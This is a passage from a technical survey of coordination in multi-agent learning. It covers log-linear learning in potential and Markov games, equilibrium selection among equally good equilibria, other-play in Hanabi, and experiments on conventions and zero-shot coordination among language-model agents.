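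Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first bound on the number of rounds that holds for potential games in general. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff, the players need a number of rounds that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of players. They argue that the exponential growth is unavoidable, because finding a near-maximum of a general potential function is NP-complete. For example, if a huge payoff table contains one good joint action and the other payoffs give no clue to where it is, the players may have to try most of the table to find it.

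Games with more structure are easier. If players are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, Maddux and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound in the number of players. Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, modify the rule for games in which players belong to a few populations and payoffs depend on each population's total behavior. The modified rule's worst-case time is roughly linear in the number of players, even if some join or leave along the way.

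Log-linear learning also requires a revising player to know what each available action would earn against the others' current actions. In a variant called binary log-linear learning, the player compares the current action with only one randomly chosen alternative. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar convergence time for this variant and show that their guarantee still holds with small amounts of noise in the payoffs.

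### What breaks when players revise together

The formula for $\mu$ assumes that only one player revises at a time. To see what can go wrong when several revise at once, suppose three players each choose one of two machines, and the team earns 1 if both machines are in use and 0 if all three choose the same one.

When two players share a machine and the third is alone on the other, either of the two can move without changing the payoff, because both machines stay in use. If both move in the same round, all three end up on one machine. This double move has zero resistance, because each of the two judged the move by the others' old actions and expected no loss. If all three then revise at once, they all move to the empty machine and share one machine again.

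These are the long-run results as the temperature goes to zero:

| Who revises in each round | Share of rounds with all three on one machine |
|---|---|
| **One random player** | 0% |
| **Each player with probability 0.1** | 0.9% |
| **Each player with probability 0.5** | 7.7% |
| **Everyone** | 100% |

This is a small team version of an example in Penna (2015), *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, where many players each want to run a job of the same size on the least busy machine. Penna proves that when any group of players may revise their choices at the same time, every allocation is stochastically stable, including the one with all jobs on a single machine. Some of these allocations are not Nash equilibria. The proof uses a result from Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), *The logit-response dynamics*, which characterises the stochastically stable states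 for any rule about who may revise when.

In the climbing game, occasional simultaneous revisions don't change which equilibrium is stable, since leaving the equilibrium worth 11 still has a resistance of at least 11. But they can lower the team's average payoff. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) derives a formula, for games built out of two-player interactions, for the long-run distribution when everyone revises every round. Under this formula, the actions in a two-player game are statistically independent. At temperature 1, a pair in the climbing game would receive −30 in about 4% of rounds and average 9.2 per round, compared with 10.9 when they revise one at a time.

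### From one state to many

Zhang and colleagues extend these rules to games with many states and a fixed number of steps. Each state at each step has its own copy of the learning rule, which treats the current $Q$-values there as payoffs. In every iteration, the players update their actions at every state, then set each state's value to the average payoff of their actions there so far. These averages are used to compute the $Q$-values one step earlier.

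The proof works backwards from the last step. The payoffs there are just the fixed rewards, so the learning rule approaches its usual long-run distribution. The average value of each last-step state therefore converges, and so do the payoffs one step earlier. Zhang and colleagues show that a rule applied to converging payoffs has the same long-run behavior as one applied to their limits. As the mistake rate goes to zero, play becomes optimal at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the first.

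In any Markov potential game, log-linear learning leads the players to a joint policy that maximises the potential. In a team Markov game, that policy is optimal.

Because the values average the payoffs from actual play, they include losses from failing to coordinate. In the entry game at temperature 3, the average payoff at state 2 is about 8.7, so joint entry is worth 7.9 instead of 9, and the players enter together only 38% of the time. They do so 87% of the time at temperature 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.5.

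When payoffs differ between players, maximising the potential may lead to an outcome that no player wants. Zhang and colleagues tested a two-stage stag hunt in which two players receive 3.75 each if both persist in hunting the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. Over 100 runs, log-linear learning moved towards hunting hares. A different rule, by Jason Marden and colleagues, moved towards hunting the stag.

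Under Marden's rule, each player is either content or discontent. A discontent player picks actions at random. A content player repeats its last action, apart from rare experiments, and stays content as long as nothing changes. If something changes, or if the player is already discontent, it ends up content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-r}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $r$ is the player's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Players therefore rarely become content unless their payoffs are high, so the outcomes that last are those with the highest total payoff.

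When applied state by state, this rule leads to joint policies that maximise the players' total value. Zhang and colleagues call such policies *Pareto optimal*, though they might not be equilibria. Another rule, by Bary Pradelski and Young, leads to the Markov perfect equilibrium with the highest total value, if a suitable equilibrium without randomisation exists. Both results require the players' payoffs to be sufficiently interdependent at every state and step. In all of these cases, players must observe each other's actions, and Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about how long convergence takes.

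### Learning only from visited states

*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) covers discounted games that never end. Players update their actions and $Q$-values only at the states they visit. The $Q$-values change more and more slowly, so log-linear learning has time to adjust to the current payoffs before those payoffs change much.

Donmez and colleagues prove that the team gets close to an optimal joint policy with probability 1. Because the temperature stays fixed, some error remains. If the $Q$-values are off by at most $e$, the bound on the loss in value is

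$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,e,$$

which is about $21e$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Players may also revise independently of one another. This adds to the error, but the addition goes to zero as revisions become rarer.

The theorem assumes that the team keeps visiting every state under any deterministic joint policy. The entry game doesn't meet this condition even if it restarts after every payoff, because players who stay out never visit state 2.

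### Without seeing the partners' actions

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives the first formal guarantee of optimality in stochastic team games for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. The players divide time into long phases, which they all start together. During a phase, each player keeps their own basic policy fixed, apart from a little random exploration, so each faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can learn accurate values by Q-learning.

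At the end of a phase, each player compares the value of their policy with the best value from recent phases. A player who has done about as well as before usually keeps the policy or moves to a best response, and rarely tries a random one. A player who has done worse tries random policies much more often. If a pair in the climbing game has recently earned 11 and then drops to 7, both players become dissatisfied and start searching again.

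With suitable settings, the long-run probability that the team is following an optimal joint policy can be as close to 1 as desired. The settings can be extreme, however. For an idealised version of the method, Yongacoglu and colleagues show that this probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i + \prod_i \left(\kappa_i/|\Pi_i|\right)}.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ and $\kappa_i$ are the probabilities that player $i$ tries a random policy when the team is doing well and when it is doing badly, respectively (this $\gamma_i$ is not a discount factor), and $|\Pi_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s deterministic policies. Two players with three actions in each of ten states have 59,049 policies each. With $\kappa_i = 0.5$, the product is about one in 14 billion. To guarantee 99%, the two $\gamma_i$ must add up to less than about $7\times10^{-13}$. The bound counts only the chance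 that both players randomly choose an optimal joint policy in the same phase, so best responses may speed up the search considerably.

The four guarantees for games with many states compare as follows. All of them require finitely many states, and none comes with a useful bound on the time needed:

| Method | What players observe | Where play ends up | Main extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal adaptive learning** | State, rewards, everyone's actions | At an optimum, with probability 1 | Every joint action tried without end in every state |
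| **Log-linear learning at every state and step** | State, rewards, everyone's actions | At an optimum, as mistakes vanish | Fixed number of steps; updates at every state |
| **Logit-Q** | State, rewards, everyone's actions | Near an optimum, with probability 1 | Every policy keeps visiting every state |
| **Phases with random search** | State, own rewards and actions | At an optimum, with probability close to 1 | Long phases that everyone starts together |

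### When players see different things

Every method in the table assumes that all players see the same state. If each has only a partial view, they can't tell whether they are in the same state game. A policy must then specify an action for every sequence of observations a player might have had. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 such sequences, so each player has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies.

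Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy in team games with partial views is NEXP-complete, even for two players and a finite number of steps. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. No learning rule with a modest amount of computation per round can therefore reach the best joint policy quickly in every such game, even if the players agree on the rule beforehand. When everyone sees the state, however, a central planner can find an optimal joint policy in time polynomial in the size of the full tables of rewards and transitions.

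## What happens when several equilibria are equally good?

The guarantees for learning rules apply to players who learn together. Suppose two engineers each train a pair of players on this table:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 |

One pair settles on (A, A) and the other on (B, B), so both pairs earn 10. If the engineers then combine one player from each pair, the new pair earns 0. Neither engineer could have found this problem through *self-play*, which tests players with the partners they trained with. It shows up only in *cross-play*, where players meet partners from a separate training run. If each pair is equally likely to settle on A or B, pairs earn an average of 10 in self-play and 5 in cross-play. In a task with ten such states, separately trained players agree in all ten with probability 1/1,024.

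None of the criteria so far can break this tie. Both equilibria are strict, so requiring admissibility or robustness to small mistakes eliminates neither. They also have equal payoffs, equal products of deviation losses and equal potentials. Swapping the names A and B for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a rule based only on payoffs has to treat the two equilibria alike. Boutilier divides the solutions into convention, learning and communication.

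### Conventions fixed in advance

A system designer can impose a convention on a team, similar to driving on the right. Boutilier proposed a general version in another 1996 paper, *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. The designer orders the players and each player's actions. When several joint actions are optimal, everyone keeps those in which player 1's action comes earliest, then uses player 2's action to choose among the rest, and so on. In the penalty game, this *lexicographic* rule picks (a0, b0).

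The rule works if all players find the same set of optimal joint actions, but players who estimate the payoffs from their own noisy experience may find different sets. If their errors lead them to rank (A, A) and (B, B) differently, each sees a single best joint action and neither applies the rule. With independent errors this happens half the time, so the players do no better than if each had chosen between A and B at random.

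Treating nearly equal estimates as ties helps players coordinate. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and the players ignore differences of up to 0.5, they miscoordinate in about one game in 2,500. But if (A, A) is really worth 9.5, the true gap equals the tolerance, so each player counts it as tied with (B, B) about half the time, and they again mismatch in half their games. Optimal adaptive learning avoids this problem by shrinking the tolerance over time.

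### A smoother equilibrium

Small errors can also make a planner switch equilibria from one state to the next. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payoff table with 1 and $\alpha$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A rule that selects the better equilibrium jumps from one to the other as $\alpha$ passes 1, so an arbitrarily small error can reverse the choice when $\alpha$ is near 1.

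Their alternative is a *risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium*. Each player chooses better actions more often but never with certainty, as in Boltzmann exploration, and gives extra weight to partner actions that would turn out badly. With enough randomness and risk aversion, there is only one such equilibrium, and it changes gradually as the estimated payoffs change.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the idea in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks fetch onions, fill a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and the team receives a reward of 20 per delivery. They have to divide the work and avoid getting in each other's way. A method that computed a Nash equilibrium at every step learned more slowly than the smoothed methods and ended with lower returns, although the difference is described as slight or absent in the caption to the learning curves.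 Gonzales and colleagues attribute the gap to inconsistent choices of equilibrium. If the first cook fetches onions in the equilibrium chosen at one step and the second cook does so in the next, the cooks can't maintain a division of labor. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolates it, for instance by making the Nash method choose consistently.

Smoothing also can't break an exact tie. If a game stays the same when A and B swap names, a unique equilibrium must too, so each player chooses A half the time. In the table above, with Boltzmann choices and no risk aversion, the equilibrium is unique only at temperatures of 5 or more, and it gives the players an average of 5. At lower temperatures there are two more equilibria, one in which both players favour A and one in which both favour B, so the players again face a selection problem.

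The results with unfamiliar partners fit this. When a partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse players kept 60–80% of their returns, while players using the Nash method or smoothing alone kept less than 40%. In cross-play, smoothing alone did about as well as the Nash method, so Gonzales and colleagues credit the improvement there to risk aversion.

### Learning a convention

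Players who will meet repeatedly can use random choices to settle on one equilibrium. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied this in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), where two players have identical interests but no shared names for their actions. They randomise until they happen to match, then use that match as a precedent. With two actions, the first match takes two rounds on average.

Players can use the history of play to distinguish actions that were indistinguishable at the start, even after a failed attempt. Suppose two players trying to match face three identical levers and pull different ones. The third lever is now the only one that nobody has pulled, so both can choose it next and be sure of matching. With five levers, a mismatch leaves three untouched, but the players can now choose between just the two they pulled. If each tosses a coin to decide, they match half the time,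 compared with a fifth of the time in the first round.

Some learning rules use this information badly. Boutilier considers players who count each other's past actions and best-respond to the counts. If they start without a preference and one goes left while the other goes right, each expects the other to repeat that choice, so both switch and miss each other again. The counts are then level, so they randomise again. They can match only in every other round, so their first match comes in the third round on average, compared with the second if they randomised every round.

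Boutilier also worried about learning that never stops. In one version of the left-or-right game, each agent ends up in the wrong place 10% of the time, and the others see only where it ended up. Two agents that have agreed to go left will therefore be separated in 18% of rounds, and a run of bad luck can lead them to abandon a good convention. Boutilier proposed that agents use evidence they can all see to rule out ways of acting until only one is left. They can then stop deliberating, and each knows that the others have stopped too.

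### Talking first

*Cheap talk* is communication that doesn't directly affect payoffs and doesn't bind anyone. One message can solve the problem. For example, player 1 announces A, and both play A. Since the payoffs are shared, player 1 has no reason to lie.

But in another equilibrium, player 2 ignores whatever player 1 says, so player 1 has no reason to say anything meaningful. Subgame perfection removes bad equilibria when player 1 makes a visible move first, but it doesn't remove this one, because the players still face the whole payoff table after a message. Talk helps the players coordinate if they share a language and expect each other to take words at their usual meaning.

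They also have to settle who speaks. If both announce an action at the same moment, their announcements may differ, and they have to try again. Suppose they get $T$ attempts, follow the first announcement that matches, and toss coins if none does. Their expected payoff is

$$10\left(1 - 2^{-(T+1)}\right),$$

which is 7.5 after one attempt and about 9.4 after three. This is Crawford and Haller's procedure again, except that the failed attempts cost nothing.

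Words without agreed meaning can also move a population to a better equilibrium, at least if the population is large. Suppose everyone plays the worse equilibrium of the Hi-Lo game, worth 4, and ignores messages. A few newcomers send an unused signal and play High only when they receive it. They earn 4 with everyone else and 10 with each other, so they spread. Arthur Robson called such a signal a *secret handshake* in 1990. It doesn't break a tie between equally good equilibria, because newcomers who coordinate on a different one earn no more than anyone else.

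When strangers meet with no shared meanings, they have to choose between equally good codes. "Red means A" works as well as "red means B", as long as both players use the same one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2007 algorithm whose agents learn to interpret each other's messages while interacting, but that takes time, and the players may meet only once.

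### Other-play

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training players separately so that they succeed with each other on their first attempt. Their designers can agree on a learning method but not on what the players will do. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

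Self-play training always ends at one of the nine, since 1.0 is the most a pair can get. But strangers can't tell those nine apart. If both pick one at random, they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd lever, they earn 0.9. More generally, if each pulls the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random among the nine, they earn

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

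which is highest at $p = 1$. The odd lever would be the right choice even if it paid only 0.12. A single player should pull it as long as the partner is more than about 11% likely to do so. The Trento students who saw 10, 10 and 9 faced the same kind of problem, and most of them went for a 10.

Other-play turns this reasoning into a training method. It starts from the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of renaming states, observations and actions that leave the rewards and the rules unchanged. Where $J$ is the expected return, ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Other-play maximises

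$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[J\big(\pi_1,\varphi(\pi_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\varphi$ is a symmetry drawn at random. In practice, each player sees the game through its own random renaming in every training episode. A policy that depends on "we both pull lever 4" then fails most of the time, because the partner's lever 4 is usually a different lever.

In the table at the start of this section, every joint policy has an other-play value of 5. Other-play can't break that tie, but the players can use this value to work out how much reward they lose because of it. If they also had a safe action that gave a reward of 6 when both chose it, other-play would select that action.

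In the penalty game, other-play can select an equilibrium well below the optimum. Swapping the two outer actions of both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, so other-play evaluates either equilibrium worth 10 as if the players had tossed coins between those actions. When the penalty $k$ is below −6, it therefore selects (a1, b1), which is worth 2. That outcome is a failure to find the optimum if the players learn together, but it's the best that strangers can do when they have no way to choose between the two equilibria worth 10.

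### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about color or rank and try to play the cards of each color in order, for a maximum score of 25. Good players convey more than the literal meaning of their hints, so many private codes are possible. Other-play used the symmetries among the five colors, which are interchangeable.

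The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Some agents also had an auxiliary task, which was to predict whether a card in their hand was playable. These are the average scores:

| Training | With own partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
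| **Self-play, auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-play, auxiliary task** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score about the same in the first column, but in the second, ordinary self-play agents score almost nothing. One of them used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and its worst partner took the same hint as "play your second card". Other-play removed most of this problem while barely lowering self-play scores. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Combining the two worked best.

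Some private codes remained. Renaming the colors stops an agent from giving blue a special meaning, but a code in which a hint about *any* color means "play your fifth card" works the same however the colors are renamed. One of the other-play agents used this code.

Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the former and 85% with the latter. In 20 comparisons of games with the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 and lower in three. The two agents came from different projects, so other-play may not account for the whole difference.

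Other-play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, and finding them in a new game is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided the need for symmetries by training all the levels of a level-k hierarchy at the same time, and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues had tried level-k training two years earlier and never got above about 2.5 points in cross-play, so how the levels are trained seems to matter a great deal. Level-k reasoning still fails with the ten levers, as it did with the payoffs of 10, 10 and 9.

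### When other-play has ties of its own

Hu and colleagues argued that if both designers use other-play, neither can do better by switching to another method. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument, which assumes that only one joint policy maximises the other-play objective, or at least that all the maximisers are compatible.

The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players receive 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They can only guess in round one, which is worth 0 on average. If they match, they can both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one, and either plan guarantees a match in round two. After a mismatch they guess again, so both plans are worth 0.5 in total on average, and both maximise the other-play objective.

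If one player repeats and the other switches, they miss each other in round two exactly when they matched in round one, and they average −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, training produced the two plans about equally often. Randomly paired players therefore average 0 and lose the benefit of having a precedent.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with the same fixed function and keeps the one with the highest score. The function can be a neural network with random weights, so long as every designer uses the same weights and the score doesn't depend on labels. They prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, and it worked in their experiments.

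They then argue that this success reveals a flaw in how the problem was posed. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary random function have agreed on a convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without one. Repeating what worked is at least a natural rule that two people might arrive at separately. In another of their games, the players' tasks differ slightly in the final round, and other-play uses this irrelevant difference to decide which player should switch levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to randomise, but no method that is optimal under the original definition does so. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that nobody has a precise way to separate what may be shared from what may not. Goranko and colleagues had earlier faced much the same difficulty in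 separating rational principles from conventions.

### Conventions among language models

Language models share a great deal of background, which might supply the missing convention. They can also create one through repeated play. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran populations of 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention the wider population.

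All four models tested reached a convention shared by the whole population, three of them within 15 population rounds. Separate populations of the same model could settle on different letters, so members of different populations could fail to coordinate, like the separately trained pairs.

With only Q and M available, populations of Llama 3.1 agents ended up at M far more often than at Q. An agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even odds, but by its third interaction this had risen to 56.3%. The bias came from how agents responded to their histories, so testing single agents on their first move would not have revealed it. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

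Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% of the population (one agent in 48) and 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was the convention.

Models that meet for the first time do much worse. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the payoff; remove the wall between them, which lowers the payoff by 5; or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob's guess earns the team 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and he can decline to guess for 0.5. The codes "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" would each earn 10 every time if both players used the same one. Without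 an agreed code, Alice should remove the wall, for a certain total of 5, unless she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light as she intends.

Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean cat, which worked well when it played with another copy of itself. GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. Several models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Over 100 games between two copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe policy.

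More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort and removed it 74% of the time at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time at any setting. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced the share of games in which it removed the wall from about 75% to 5%. It then turned the light on for both animals, so the supposed shared understanding didn't exist.

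Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play the game. Many of these programs used alphabetical order, much like Boutilier's convention, but not all in the same way. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each comes first in its list. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". The order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

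Labels can make the choice ambiguous even when one option has the highest payoff. In one game, the models could choose a lever worth 1.01, the highest payoff available, or a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

As a remedy, the researchers propose a short text that all developers would add to their agents' instructions. It tells an agent to avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check by asking whether an equivalent convention would have worked just as well. With this text, both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall every time and earned 5. The text reduced the rate of coordination failures in five of nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok. It had much less effect on the written programs.

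The same text also stopped agents from learning conventions. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog with neutral labels, a pair can guess in the first round, see whether the guess was right, and use the resulting code from then on. This strategy earns 90 on average. Without the text, Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both gave up reward to reveal the answer in every round and earned exactly 50.
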